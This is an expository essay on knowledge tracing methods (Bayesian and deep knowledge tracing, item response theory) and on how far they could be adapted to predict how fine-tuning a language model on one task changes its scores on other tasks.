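# Knowledge tracing as a template for predicting how fine-tuning transfers between tasks in language models

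## Knowledge tracing and the problem of forecasting fine-tuning

Knowledge tracing is a family of statistical methods that use a running record of a student's right and wrong answers to estimate what the student has learned, then use that estimate to predict later answers. It was developed within tutoring software. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a program that taught college students the programming language Lisp. The program kept an estimate of the probability that each student had learned each of 35 programming rules, and it assigned more exercises on a rule until that probability reached 0.95.

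People who train language models face a similar forecasting problem. They often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a chosen dataset. This also changes how well the model does on tasks outside the dataset.

Suppose a pupil has answered twelve questions on fractions, nine of them correctly, with most of the mistakes near the start. A tutoring program now has to predict the pupil's first answer on ratios. It has no record of the pupil's work on ratios, so its prediction has to rest on an assumption about what ratios and fractions have in common. A developer faces a similar problem when they know a model's scores in mathematics and coding, plan to fine-tune it on mathematics, and want to predict the effect on coding. They could train the model and test it, but that requires a full training run for each dataset under consideration. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026)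 studied how well one can predict a run's result before committing to it, using more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The hope behind the analogy is that the pupil's problem has a worked-out solution which the developer can borrow.

### Skills, mastery and the record of answers

A skill, also called a knowledge component in education research, is a unit of ability that several questions or tasks draw on, such as finding a common denominator. Mastery is a learner's level on a skill. Nobody observes mastery directly, so a model has to infer it from the learner's answers.

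Knowledge tracing starts from a response sequence, the ordered record of which questions a learner received and which ones the learner answered correctly. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) represents each step as a triple of the exercise, a 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, and any side information such as response time. The order matters because two wrong answers followed by two right ones suggest that a student has just learned something, while the reverse order suggests lucky guesses or forgetting. A plain average gives both students 50%. The survey defines knowledge tracing as both following the student's changing knowledge and predicting future performance, and it criticizes work that does only the second. The estimate of mastery may matter even to a developer who only wants predictions, because it is supposed to make it possible to use answers about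 fractions to predict performance on ratios, where there are no past answers to extrapolate from.

The two best-known versions are Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) and deep knowledge tracing (DKT). BKT treats mastery of each skill as a hidden yes-or-no state and updates its probability after each answer. DKT trains a recurrent neural network to track all the skills together in one learned vector.

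Most of these models need a task-skill map to connect answers with skills. The map is a table with a row for each question, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the question needs the skill. In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, it is called a Q-matrix. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) credits the first formal version to Tatsuoka in 1983 and identifies building the table, which experts have historically done by hand, as the main obstacle to using such models at scale.

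Filling in the table requires assumptions about transfer, the change in performance on one task caused by training on another. In Corbett and Anderson's Lisp tutor, for example, students first learned three functions that extract parts of a simple list, and later had to use them on lists nested inside other lists. The tutor used a single rule for all three functions in that later step, so practice with any of them counted as practice with the others. Students found three other functions, which build lists, harder to learn, and the designers did not assume that knowledge of these would generalize. They wrote nine separate rules, one for each function in each of three contexts, so practice in one context did not count as practice in another.

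Researchers have begun to use language models to generate maps of the skills each question requires. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini list the skills behind 9,523 benchmark questions, then grouped the resulting 13,276 distinct descriptions into 100 skills. Three human annotators checked 780 of the question-skill pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote. That is decent for an automatic procedure, but it means they rejected about one pair in six, and the check could not detect skills missing from the map. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn that a wrong or overly coarse list of skills produces mastery estimates that are consistent with one another but wrong about the student.

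### From ability to a correct answer

Mastery has to become a probability before anyone can check it against answers. Item response theory (IRT), a branch of psychometrics older than knowledge tracing, supplies the usual formula. In its simplest form each learner has one number for ability, each question has one number for difficulty, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a learner has ability 1.5 and a question has difficulty 0.5, the gap is 1 and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. On a question of difficulty 2.5, the gap is −1 and the chance drops to about 0.27. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

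The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a forecast of score gains has to account for where the learner starts. Suppose training raises ability by one point. A learner whose ability equaled the question's difficulty goes from a score of 0.50 to 0.73, while one who started three points above it goes from 0.95 to 0.98. The first gain is about eight times the second.

The learner in the formula doesn't have to be human. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the formula to language models, with the models as test-takers and benchmark questions as the test. It also fits a version that multiplies the gap by each question's discrimination, a number that sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

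One ability cannot describe a learner who is good at algebra and bad at code, so the multidimensional form uses several. In the version that *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) sets out, each question has a weight for each ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ + … − difficulty)))

Suppose a model has ability 1 in calculation and 0.5 in programming. Question X, a numerical coding problem, has weights of 1 on calculation and 2 on programming. Question Y, a pure coding problem, has weights of 0 and 2. Both have difficulty 1. The sum for X is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which gives the model a 0.73 chance of answering correctly. The sum for Y is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which gives a chance of 0.50. If fine-tuning on mathematics raises calculation to 2 and leaves programming unchanged, the chance on X rises to 0.88 and the chance on Y stays at 0.50. If the same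 training also lowers programming to 0, the chance on X returns to 0.73 and the chance on Y falls to 0.27, so a developer who tested only X would see no change.

In this picture, training on one task affects another through the abilities they share. If no weight is negative, a score can fall only if some ability has fallen. Arda and colleagues build this restriction into their more flexible model, in which a higher mastery value never lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer. Such a model can therefore explain a drop in coding after mathematics training only if the training damaged some ability.

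Fitting the multidimensional form requires many answers. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their model, like the formulas above, treats each test-taker's abilities as fixed. Knowledge tracing extends this approach by letting abilities change from one answer to the next.

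The usual metric for predictions of this kind is AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. For example, suppose a predictor gave 0.9 and 0.6 to two correct answers, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two wrong ones. It ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Arda and colleagues' model reaches about 0.82 on questions that appeared in its training data with other models' answers, and 0.72 on questions that did not.

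AUC is less informative for the developer's purpose than it appears. It measures only ranking, so halving all of an accurate predictor's probabilities would make every expected score wrong but leave its AUC unchanged. Pooling answers to easy and hard questions also lets a predictor rank them well from question difficulty alone, without any information about the particular learner or how that learner will change.

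### What the forecast has to predict

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Fine-tuning starts from one checkpoint and ends at another. Many developers now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, the adapter, in each layer. It is "low-rank" because the adapter changes each large table of weights by the product of two much thinner tables, which leaves far fewer numbers to train. (The method also turns up on the other side of the analogy: *Next Token Knowledge Tracing* (2025) uses LoRA to train language models to predict the answers of human students.)

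Adapters leave the original weights unchanged, so many separate training runs can start from the same checkpoint. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter for Llama 3.2 3B on each of nine datasets and ran each resulting model on ten tests. Subtracting the original model's scores gives a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each training task, a column for each test task, and the change in performance in each cell.

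The thing to forecast is one entry of that table, for a given starting checkpoint:

transfer from A to B = expected score on B after training on A − score on B before

The word "expected" is there because two runs with the same data can end differently, depending on the order of the examples and other random choices. The target is the average over such runs, and a single run is only one sample. "Training on A" has to specify the method and amount of training as well as the dataset, because the method can change even the sign of the transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train the same base model on mathematics alone. The base model scored 29.7 on a coding benchmark. Training it to imitate a stronger model's written solutions lowered that score to 21.9, a transfer of −7.8, whereas reinforcement learning that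 rewarded correct final answers raised it to 40.6, a transfer of +10.9.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, use almost the same definition. They divide the difference by the strength of the training, so that short and long runs are comparable, and compute it for several capabilities at once. The resulting list of changes is the checkpoint's training response. They start with the example of two checkpoints that have identical scores in mathematics, code, science and reading. One might learn a new skill quickly while the other forgets neighbouring skills, and their current scores would not predict which checkpoint would do which.

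A tutoring program predicts a level, the chance that a student will answer correctly in his or her current state, whereas a developer has to predict how much fine-tuning will change a model's score. A method can be very good at predicting levels and still be useless for predicting changes. Most strong models stay fairly strong after a modest amount of fine-tuning, so predicting that the coding score will stay about the same may come close to the later score in many cases. But this amounts to predicting zero transfer every time, and any method borrowed from knowledge tracing has to beat that forecast.

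### The analogy in five premises

Some researchers have already used models of student mastery to study how training changes language models. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model called DINA, which assumes that strength in one required skill cannot make up for lack of another. It applies DINA to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems, before and after fine-tuning on machine-generated data. Estimated mastery rose in some areas that were already strong, such as problems about money, and fell in weak ones such as algebra. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) applies knowledge tracing and related methods to checkpoints from "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Both papers estimate mastery after training from the trained model's own answers, whereas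 a forecast would have to predict it before the training took place.

To get it, a forecaster would estimate the checkpoint's mastery from its past answers, look up which skills the training data exercises, and work out how far the training will move those skills and any related ones. The item response formula would then turn the new mastery values into an expected score on task B. The procedure depends on five premises:

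1. A few latent skills, meaning skills that nobody observes directly, explain a learner's performance across many tasks.
2. Each task can be mapped to the skills it needs.
3. Practice changes mastery by a stable rule.
4. Relations between skills that show up in learners' answers reveal what training on one skill does to another.
5. There are enough comparable learners to fit the model.

Not all tutoring systems use every premise on the list. The Lisp tutor used a simple version of the third, in which each chance to apply a programming rule could move it from unlearned to learned, and a learned rule was never forgotten. It relied on the fifth by giving every student the same learning rates, which its designers had estimated from earlier students. It did not need the fourth, because BKT tracks each skill separately and lets practice on one affect another only where the task-skill map counts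 them as the same skill.

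## Mastery as a hidden yes-or-no state in Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson adapted the Lisp tutor's running estimate of mastery from a procedure that the psychologist Richard Atkinson published in 1972. The calculation needs four numbers for each skill:

- Initial mastery is the probability that a student knows the skill before the first exercise. In the Lisp course, this covered whatever students had picked up from reading the text.
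- Learning is the probability that one exercise moves a student from not knowing the skill to knowing it.
- Guess is the probability of a correct answer from a student who does not know the skill.
- Slip is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does.

Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model. Only the student's answers are visible, and the state behind them is hidden. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for fitting these models, states a matching condition for answers, that earlier answers don't help predict the current answer once the student's current state is known.

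These are strong assumptions. They imply that a student who learned fractions ten minutes ago is exactly as likely to slip as one who has known them for years, and that a student who still doesn't know fractions is as likely to learn them from the tenth exercise as from the first.

### From an answer to a new estimate

Suppose 1,000 students start on a skill with initial mastery 0.3, learning 0.1, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1. Then 300 of them know the skill, and 270 of those answer the first question correctly. Of the 700 who don't know it, 140 guess correctly. That makes 410 correct answers, so a student who answers correctly has mastered the skill with probability 270/410, or 0.66.

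The first step used Bayes' rule, and the second accounts for learning from the exercise itself. Of the 140 students who guessed correctly, 10%, or 14, learn the skill, so 284 of the 410 know it and the estimate rises to 0.69. The chance that one of these 410 students gets the next question right is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2, or 0.68.

Of the 590 wrong answers, 30 come from students who know the skill but slipped and 560 from students who don't know it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a student who answered wrong knows the skill is 30/590, or 0.05. Then 56 of the 560 learn the skill from the exercise, which raises the estimate to 86/590, or 0.15, and the chance of a correct answer next time is 0.30.

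In symbols, with m for the estimate before the answer and m′ for the estimate after Bayes' rule:

After a correct answer: m′ = m(1 − slip) / [m(1 − slip) + (1 − m) × guess]

After a wrong answer: m′ = m × slip / [m × slip + (1 − m)(1 − guess)]

Learning step: new m = m′ + (1 − m′) × learning

Prediction: P(correct) = m(1 − slip) + (1 − m) × guess

With these parameters, three correct answers in a row raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.69, 0.92 and 0.98, past the Lisp tutor's threshold of 0.95. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, showed that an endless run of wrong answers pushes the estimate toward a floor of (1 − guess) × learning / (1 − guess − slip), which is 0.11 in this example. The floor exists because every exercise, including a failed one, gives the student another chance to learn. Oddly, a wrong answer raises the estimate for a student who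 starts below the floor. If initial mastery were 0.05, a wrong first answer would raise it to 0.11.

In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro rule out this case by requiring initial mastery to lie above the floor. They also require guess and slip to add up to no more than 1. If the sum were larger, students who didn't know a skill would answer correctly more often than students who did, and a correct answer would lower the estimate of mastery.

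### The average learning curve

Averaged over many students, the model becomes much simpler. The share of students who don't know the skill starts at 1 − initial and shrinks by a factor of 1 − learning with every exercise. After n exercises it is (1 − initial)(1 − learning)ⁿ. Students who know the skill answer correctly with probability 1 − slip, and the others fall short of that by 1 − slip − guess. So the expected share of correct answers on the next question is

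(1 − slip) − (1 − slip − guess)(1 − initial)(1 − learning)ⁿ

In the example, this is 0.9 − 0.49 × 0.9ⁿ. It starts at 0.41, reaches 0.46 after one exercise and 0.73 after ten, and levels off at 0.9.

The curve is exponential because BKT assumes that the learning probability never changes. Van de Sande was not sure that real learning follows an exponential, and cited a study of physics students in which a power law, whose gains taper off more slowly, fitted even individual students better. If that holds more widely, the analogy's third premise, that practice changes mastery by a stable rule, would need a different rule from BKT's.

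### What the answers can determine

Guess and initial mastery affect the average curve only through the product (1 − slip − guess)(1 − initial), which is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in the example. If initial mastery is 0 and guess is 0.41, with slip and learning unchanged, the product is 0.49 × 1, so the curve is identical. But average mastery after five exercises is 0.59 in the original version and 0.41 in the other.

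Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, raised non-identifiability as a basic objection to student modeling. A model is identifiable if enough data would single out one set of parameters. They gave three sets that produce essentially the same performance curve, with initial mastery of 0.56, 0.36 and 0.01 and guess rates of 0, 0.30 and 0.53. By their count, a student needs 24 practice opportunities to master the skill under the first set and 32 under the last. A tutor that stops at mastery would therefore assign a third more practice if the fitting software returned the last set instead of the first.

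But the average curve throws away most of the data. It records how many students got the second question right and ignores whether they were the same students who got the first one right. Keeping that information separates the two versions of the example:

| | Initial 0.3, guess 0.2 | Initial 0, guess 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Second answer correct, all students | 0.46 | 0.46 |
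| Second answer correct after a correct first answer | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Second answer correct after a wrong first answer | 0.30 | 0.46 |

In the right-hand version, nobody knows the skill at the start, so the first answer is a guess and doesn't help predict the second. In the left-hand version, the first answer helps distinguish students who know the skill from those who don't. Out of 1,000 students, about 281 would get both questions right in the left-hand version and 188 in the right-hand one, a difference that any decent dataset would show.

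Van de Sande had already pointed out that the problem disappears once the model uses each student's own right and wrong answers. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) used an existing theorem about hidden Markov models to prove that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. Identifying the parameters requires at least three answers per student. Two answers can form only four patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers to determine four parameters.

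Beck and Chang were wrong about the mathematics, but their concern still applies in another form. Identifiability guarantees that fitting recovers the right parameters only with unlimited data from students who learn the way the model assumes. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted BKT to data generated by other kinds of learning and found that the best-fitting parameters could contradict their names, a problem they call semantic model degeneracy. For instance, a fitted "guess" rate might be too high to plausibly represent guessing.

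In Beck and Chang's data, two versions of BKT predicted almost equally well but implied very different amounts of practice. They fitted the model to the records of 360 children using a reading tutor, treating each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill. Standard fitting implied that a child would need 302 practice opportunities to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". When they refitted the model with priors, which are starting beliefs about plausible parameter values that the data can override, the figures dropped to 24, 16 and 15. AUC on children whose data were not used in the fitting rose only from 0.614 to 0.620, so a developer who compared the two models on prediction alone would hardly have noticed that the first one's practice estimates were absurd.

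Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, replaced the yes-or-no state with a continuous level of mastery for each topic, which rises with practice and falls with forgetting. Fitting the model to simulated students whose schedules included rest periods and periods of practice on a single topic recovered the true parameters almost exactly. On ordinary logs from real students, the fitted forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with topic difficulty, which appears to show that students forget harder topics faster.

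The fitted forgetting rates reflected how often students got each topic right, not how much they forgot. The correlation remained after the order of the answers was scrambled, which destroys any information about forgetting. A single forgetting rate for all topics also predicted answers just as accurately as separate rates did. The rates could reflect students' scores because, in the model's equations, a higher forgetting rate lowers the expected share of correct answers on a topic.

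A model can therefore predict answers well even when its mastery values are meaningless, and such values would not help forecast scores on untested tasks. Kostanian and Beklaryan's simulations suggest a remedy: designing the practice schedule so that the parameters can be told apart, though schools can rarely do this.

### Why transfer between skills is zero

BKT handles several skills by running a separate copy of the model for each. *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) describes how BKT splits a student's responses into one sequence per skill, keeping the order of answers within each skill but discarding the order between skills. BKT therefore treats three exercises on skill A followed by three on skill B the same as an alternating series, although psychologists have found that alternating produces better performance. Each copy has four parameters, so 50 skills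 require 200.

Take the pupil who answered nine of twelve fraction questions correctly and now faces a first question on ratios. If ratios have the parameters of the running example, BKT gives the pupil a 0.41 chance of getting it right. Had the pupil got all twelve fraction questions wrong, the chance would still be 0.41. In general,

P(correct on B, given all answers on A and B) = P(correct on B, given the answers on B)

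Practice on A therefore never changes the expected score on B, so the transfer from A to B is zero for every pair of distinct skills. BKT would give this result for any dataset, because it has no parameter for one skill's effect on another. Finding no transfer after fitting BKT to student data is therefore not evidence about whether practice on one skill helps students with another.

The independence assumption combines two claims, which can fail separately. The first is that answers on A carry no information about B. Khajah and colleagues found otherwise in data from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, where students' average accuracy on the skills they had studied so far had a correlation of 0.39 with their accuracy on the next skill. The second claim is that practice on A does not affect mastery of B. The correlation doesn't settle this, because students who are better at mathematics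 in general would do well on both skills even if practice on one never helped with the other.

The only way to avoid predicting zero transfer is to count both kinds of question as one skill in the task-skill map. Transfer is therefore all or nothing, and a developer who expects mathematics training to help coding a little cannot express that in the map.

### Why mastery never falls

Classic BKT also sets the probability of forgetting to zero. This was reasonable originally, because tutors used the model over short stretches of practice, but it makes the model account for a decline in a strange way.

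Suppose a student gets five questions right and then five wrong, with the parameters of the running example. The probability that the student knows the skill is above 0.99 after the fifth question and 0.17 after the tenth. In the model, students never lose mastery, so the wrong answers must lower the estimate of what the student knew earlier. If the student knew the skill from the beginning, the wrong answers were five slips in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the student had not learned it by the fifth question, the right answers were five lucky guesses, which has a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Given all ten answers, the probability that the student knew the skill at the fifth question drops to 0.06.

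Failures still change BKT's estimate after it has inferred mastery, so Khajah and colleagues go too far when they write that a long run of failures cannot change what it infers. But failures cannot lead BKT to infer that the student once knew the skill and has lost it.

Under these two assumptions, practice on a skill never lowers the expected score on that skill, provided guess and slip add up to less than 1, and does not affect the score on any other skill. A transfer matrix based on classic BKT therefore has no negative entries, so it cannot represent the negative transfer that occurs when developers fine-tune language models.

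### Adding forgetting

The simplest repair is a fifth parameter, the probability that a student who knows the skill loses it between one exercise and the next. Pradhan and colleagues give the new version of the learning step:

new m = m′ × (1 − forgetting) + (1 − m′) × learning

With forgetting at 0.05, a correct first answer in the example gives an estimate of 0.66 instead of 0.69. The difference is larger for the student with five right answers and five wrong ones. The probability that this student knew the skill at the fifth question rises from 0.06 in the classic model to 0.80, because forgetting is a much more likely explanation than five lucky guesses. Average mastery now settles where gains and losses balance, at learning / (learning + forgetting), or about two thirds, instead of climbing to 1.

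Khajah and colleagues extend this to practice on other skills by treating each exercise as one opportunity to forget, whichever skill it belongs to. If a student does two exercises on skill A back to back, the probability of forgetting A in between is 0.05. If two exercises on skill B come between them, there are three opportunities to forget A, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14.

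Work on B can now lower the expected score on A, so this version includes a crude form of negative transfer. The loss depends only on how many exercises came in between, so geometry exercises would lower the expected algebra score exactly as much as the same number of French exercises.

### Adding student ability

Corbett and Anderson saw a problem with giving every student the same parameters. The 25 students in their study did 40 required exercises and then between 1 and 49 remedial ones, depending on how many the tutor assigned. All of them finished with an estimated mastery of at least 0.95 on every rule, so the number of remedial exercises should not have predicted their quiz scores. But students who had needed more remedial exercises tended to do worse on the quiz (the correlation was −0.44).

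Corbett and Anderson allowed for other causes, such as study habits and the different programming environment used for the quiz. But they suspected that shared parameters overestimated mastery for weak students and underestimated it for strong ones. When they split the class by quiz score and fitted each half separately, initial mastery was about 30% higher and learning about 10% higher in the higher-scoring half.

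One way to let students differ is to combine BKT with item response theory. Khajah's *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* reviews and extends models in which a student's ability and a question's difficulty shift the guess and slip probabilities. A strong student might have a guess rate of 0.35 and a slip rate of 0.05, where the average student has 0.2 and 0.1. The strong student's chance of answering a first ratio question correctly would then be 0.53 instead of 0.41. Khajah's own version uses several abilities and estimates them for a new student as the answers come in, so it does not have to treat every new student as average.

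In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) instead give each student a personal set of the four parameters, which applies to all skills. Since these values are unknown at first, the system starts with a list of candidates and gives more weight to the ones that fit the student's answers. Suppose the learning probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, and the other parameters are as before. A wrong answer followed by a right one is more likely from a fast learner, so it raises the probability that the value is 0.4 from 50% to 62%. The system keeps these updated probabilities when the student moves on to a new skill.

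Under both methods, the pupil's answers on fractions affect the forecast for ratios, but only because they are evidence of how able or how quick the pupil is. Both methods still assume that practicing fractions doesn't change the pupil's mastery of ratios. A forecaster who added ability to BKT might therefore predict scores on untested skills much better, but would still predict zero transfer from training.

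### Discovering and linking skills

Another repair is to learn the task-skill map from students' answers instead of taking it from the experts' table. The program searches for a grouping of questions under which the answers in each group look like a BKT learning curve. Suppose a student works through questions labeled A, B and C. If learning A reliably goes with learning B, the program merges A and B into one skill and leaves C separate. Khajah and colleagues add a prior that favors the experts' grouping, so the program departs from it only where the answers support a different one. Khajah's later version can also use the text of the questions.

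Skill discovery might find a link that no expert thought of, but it keeps the all-or-nothing choice. Khajah's program also favors the grouping that best fits the answers. Because BKT assumes that all questions on a skill are equally hard, the program could group two questions partly because students find them equally difficult.

To represent partial transfer, a model has to connect the hidden states, so that knowing fractions changes the probability of learning ratios. *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) credits Käser and colleagues with modeling such dependencies in 2014 using dynamic Bayesian networks, which generalize the hidden Markov model to many linked variables. Khajah and colleagues also considered connecting their models, but judged it somewhat complex and merged similar skills instead.

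Thirty-five independent rules, as in the Lisp tutor, need 35 separate yes-or-no estimates. If any rule can depend on any other, the model may have to keep a probability for each of the 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) combinations of learned and unlearned rules. Practical versions therefore restrict which skills can affect which, and someone has to choose the restrictions. Even Kostanian and Beklaryan's model, which has a full matrix of transfer between topics, rules out negative transfer in advance. They constrain every entry to be zero or positive, on the grounds that practicing one concept cannot reduce mastery of another.

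## Mastery as a learned vector in deep knowledge tracing

In BKT, practice on fractions can change the forecast for ratios only if someone merges the two skills or specifies in advance which links to allow. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) uses a neural network to learn such links from data. It replaces BKT's separate yes-or-no states with one list of numbers, the hidden vector, which summarizes the student's answers so far. The network learns how to update this vector after each answer and how to use it to predict performance on each exercise.

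*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. It uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and passes its hidden vector from each step to the next.

### From an answer to a forecast for every exercise

DKT represents each answer as a list of 2M numbers, where M is the number of exercises. Each position stands for one combination of exercise and result, and the list has a 1 in the position that matches what happened and a 0 everywhere else. With two exercises, on fractions and ratios, a right answer on fractions could be (1, 0, 0, 0) and a wrong one (0, 0, 1, 0). Right and wrong answers to the same exercise therefore get separate weights in the network. Piech and colleagues found that encoding the exercise and the result separately made the predictions worse. For datasets with very many exercises, they gave each combination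 a much shorter fixed random vector.

The answer then updates the hidden vector:

new hidden vector = tanh(input weights × answer + recurrent weights × old hidden vector + constants)

The function tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. A second equation turns the vector into a probability for every exercise at once:

P(correct) = σ(output weights × hidden vector + constants)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in item response theory. The entry for the next exercise is the forecast for the student's answer to it.

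Piech and colleagues used a vector of 200 numbers, but one number is enough to show how the model works. Suppose the hidden number starts at 0, the recurrent weight is 0.5, and a right answer on fractions contributes 0.8 while a wrong one contributes −0.8. The forecast is σ(2 × hidden) for fractions and σ(hidden − 0.5) for ratios.

| Answers on fractions so far | Hidden number | Forecast for fractions | Forecast for ratios |
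|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Right | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Right, then wrong | −0.44 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Wrong, then right | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

After one right answer, the ratios forecast moves about half as far as the fractions forecast, even though the student has not attempted a ratios question. The weights can also be negative, so a right answer on one exercise can lower the forecast for another. DKT can therefore represent partial and negative links between exercises, which classic BKT cannot.

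Training adjusts all the weights together to minimize the loss, which is the sum, over every answer in the record, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to that answer. If the student in the second row attempts ratios next, a right answer adds −ln 0.54, or 0.62, to the loss, and a wrong one adds −ln 0.46, or 0.78.

The loss at each step depends only on the forecast for the exercise the student attempts next. In a dataset with 69 kinds of exercise, the other 68 forecasts go unchecked. This may be why DKT predicts recorded answers accurately but often gives inconsistent estimates for individual skills when used in a live tutor. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report this problem in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems* and suspect that the loss function is the cause.

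### The reported lead over BKT

On the ASSISTments data, Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT and 0.67 for BKT. The best earlier result for a BKT variant was 0.69, and predicting each exercise's average score gave 0.62. On 1.4 million answers from 47,495 students at Khan Academy, a free online school, DKT scored 0.85 and BKT 0.68.

They also simulated students whose exercises drew on up to five concepts, and gave the models only the exercise numbers. DKT predicted as well as an oracle that knew the simulation's true parameters and had to estimate only the students' knowledge. (They went on to use trained networks to map influences between exercises and to plan practice.)

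DKT's lead of 0.19 on ASSISTments was enormous for the field, and Khajah and colleagues looked for its source. When they ran classic BKT themselves, it scored an AUC of 0.73. They suspect that the original comparison computed AUC in two different ways. Piech and colleagues' code for DKT pools the answers on all skills into one ranking, whereas the BKT figure looks more like an average of separate AUCs for each skill.

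AUC can be much higher when pooled across skills than within each skill. Suppose students get 90 of 100 questions right on an easy skill and 30 of 100 on a hard one, and a predictor gives 0.9 to every easy question and 0.3 to every hard one. Its AUC within each skill is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish between students. Its pooled AUC is 0.81 because most of the right answers come from the easy skill.

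Adding forgetting raised BKT from 0.73 to 0.83, which left only 0.03 of the original lead. Khajah and colleagues then compared DKT with a version of BKT that had forgetting, student ability and skill discovery:

| Dataset | Extended BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering course | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Middle-school Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

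The averages are almost equal, but for 50 skills, DKT with 200 hidden units has about 250,000 parameters, compared with 200 for classic BKT and 250 for BKT with forgetting. Adding student ability and skill discovery to BKT increases its parameter count, but a person can still interpret each parameter.

Khajah and colleagues concluded that DKT does well because it is flexible enough to pick up simple regularities, and that it does not discover a deep new representation of knowledge. Equal scores don't quite prove this, since two models can reach the same AUC in different ways, but they do mean that DKT's accuracy is poor evidence for a richer account of learning.

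The "forgetting" that helped so much on ASSISTments may actually reflect lapses in concentration. It makes the model give more weight to recent answers, and Khajah and colleagues suggest this helps because a student who got the last question wrong while distracted is probably still distracted. They found that a decaying average of past answers, with a half-life of about five questions, fitted the ASSISTments data better than classic BKT did. A model can thus become more accurate by tracking a student's concentration, even though its hidden state is usually described as knowledge.

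### Duplicate rows in the benchmark

Some of DKT's lead came from an error in the data. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues found duplicate records in the ASSISTments file. *Back to the basics* (Wilson, Karklin and colleagues, 2016) explains why such duplicates favored DKT. When a question needed two skills, the file listed the same answer in two consecutive rows. DKT reads the rows for all skills in order, so it had already received the answer when it had to predict the second row. BKT splits the record by skill, so it usually doesn't receive the same answer twice in one sequence.

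About a quarter of the rows were copies. If a predictor gets 70% of the genuine rows and all of the copies right, its accuracy is 77.5%.

DKT's advantage disappeared once Wilson and colleagues removed the copies. Item response models that re-estimate one ability per student after every answer matched or beat DKT on ASSISTments, on 3.7 million answers from an algebra tutor, and on data from the education company Knewton. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because DKT was too slow to train on individual questions in the larger datasets. It had to use broader labels, while the item response models could learn how hard each question was.

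One of their models let a student's ability drift at random between answers, by an amount tuned to the data. On the algebra data, the best amount was zero, so predictions were best with ability held constant, even though the students were presumably learning algebra.

DKT did better in later comparisons. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier findings as contradictory. According to *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (Pavlik and Eglington), DKT performed best on four of the nine datasets that Gervet and colleagues tested and was rarely far behind on the others.

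### What the hidden vector represents

Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, tested whether the hidden vector records which skills a student has mastered, as the name "knowledge tracing" suggests. They simulated a student who answers 100 questions in a row on a single skill, all correctly, and repeated this for three randomly chosen skills. The network's internal values started out different but ended up nearly the same, whichever skill the student had practiced. After 20 right answers, the network predicted a better than even chance of a correct answer on most skills. A student who got everything wrong also ended in a common, low state.

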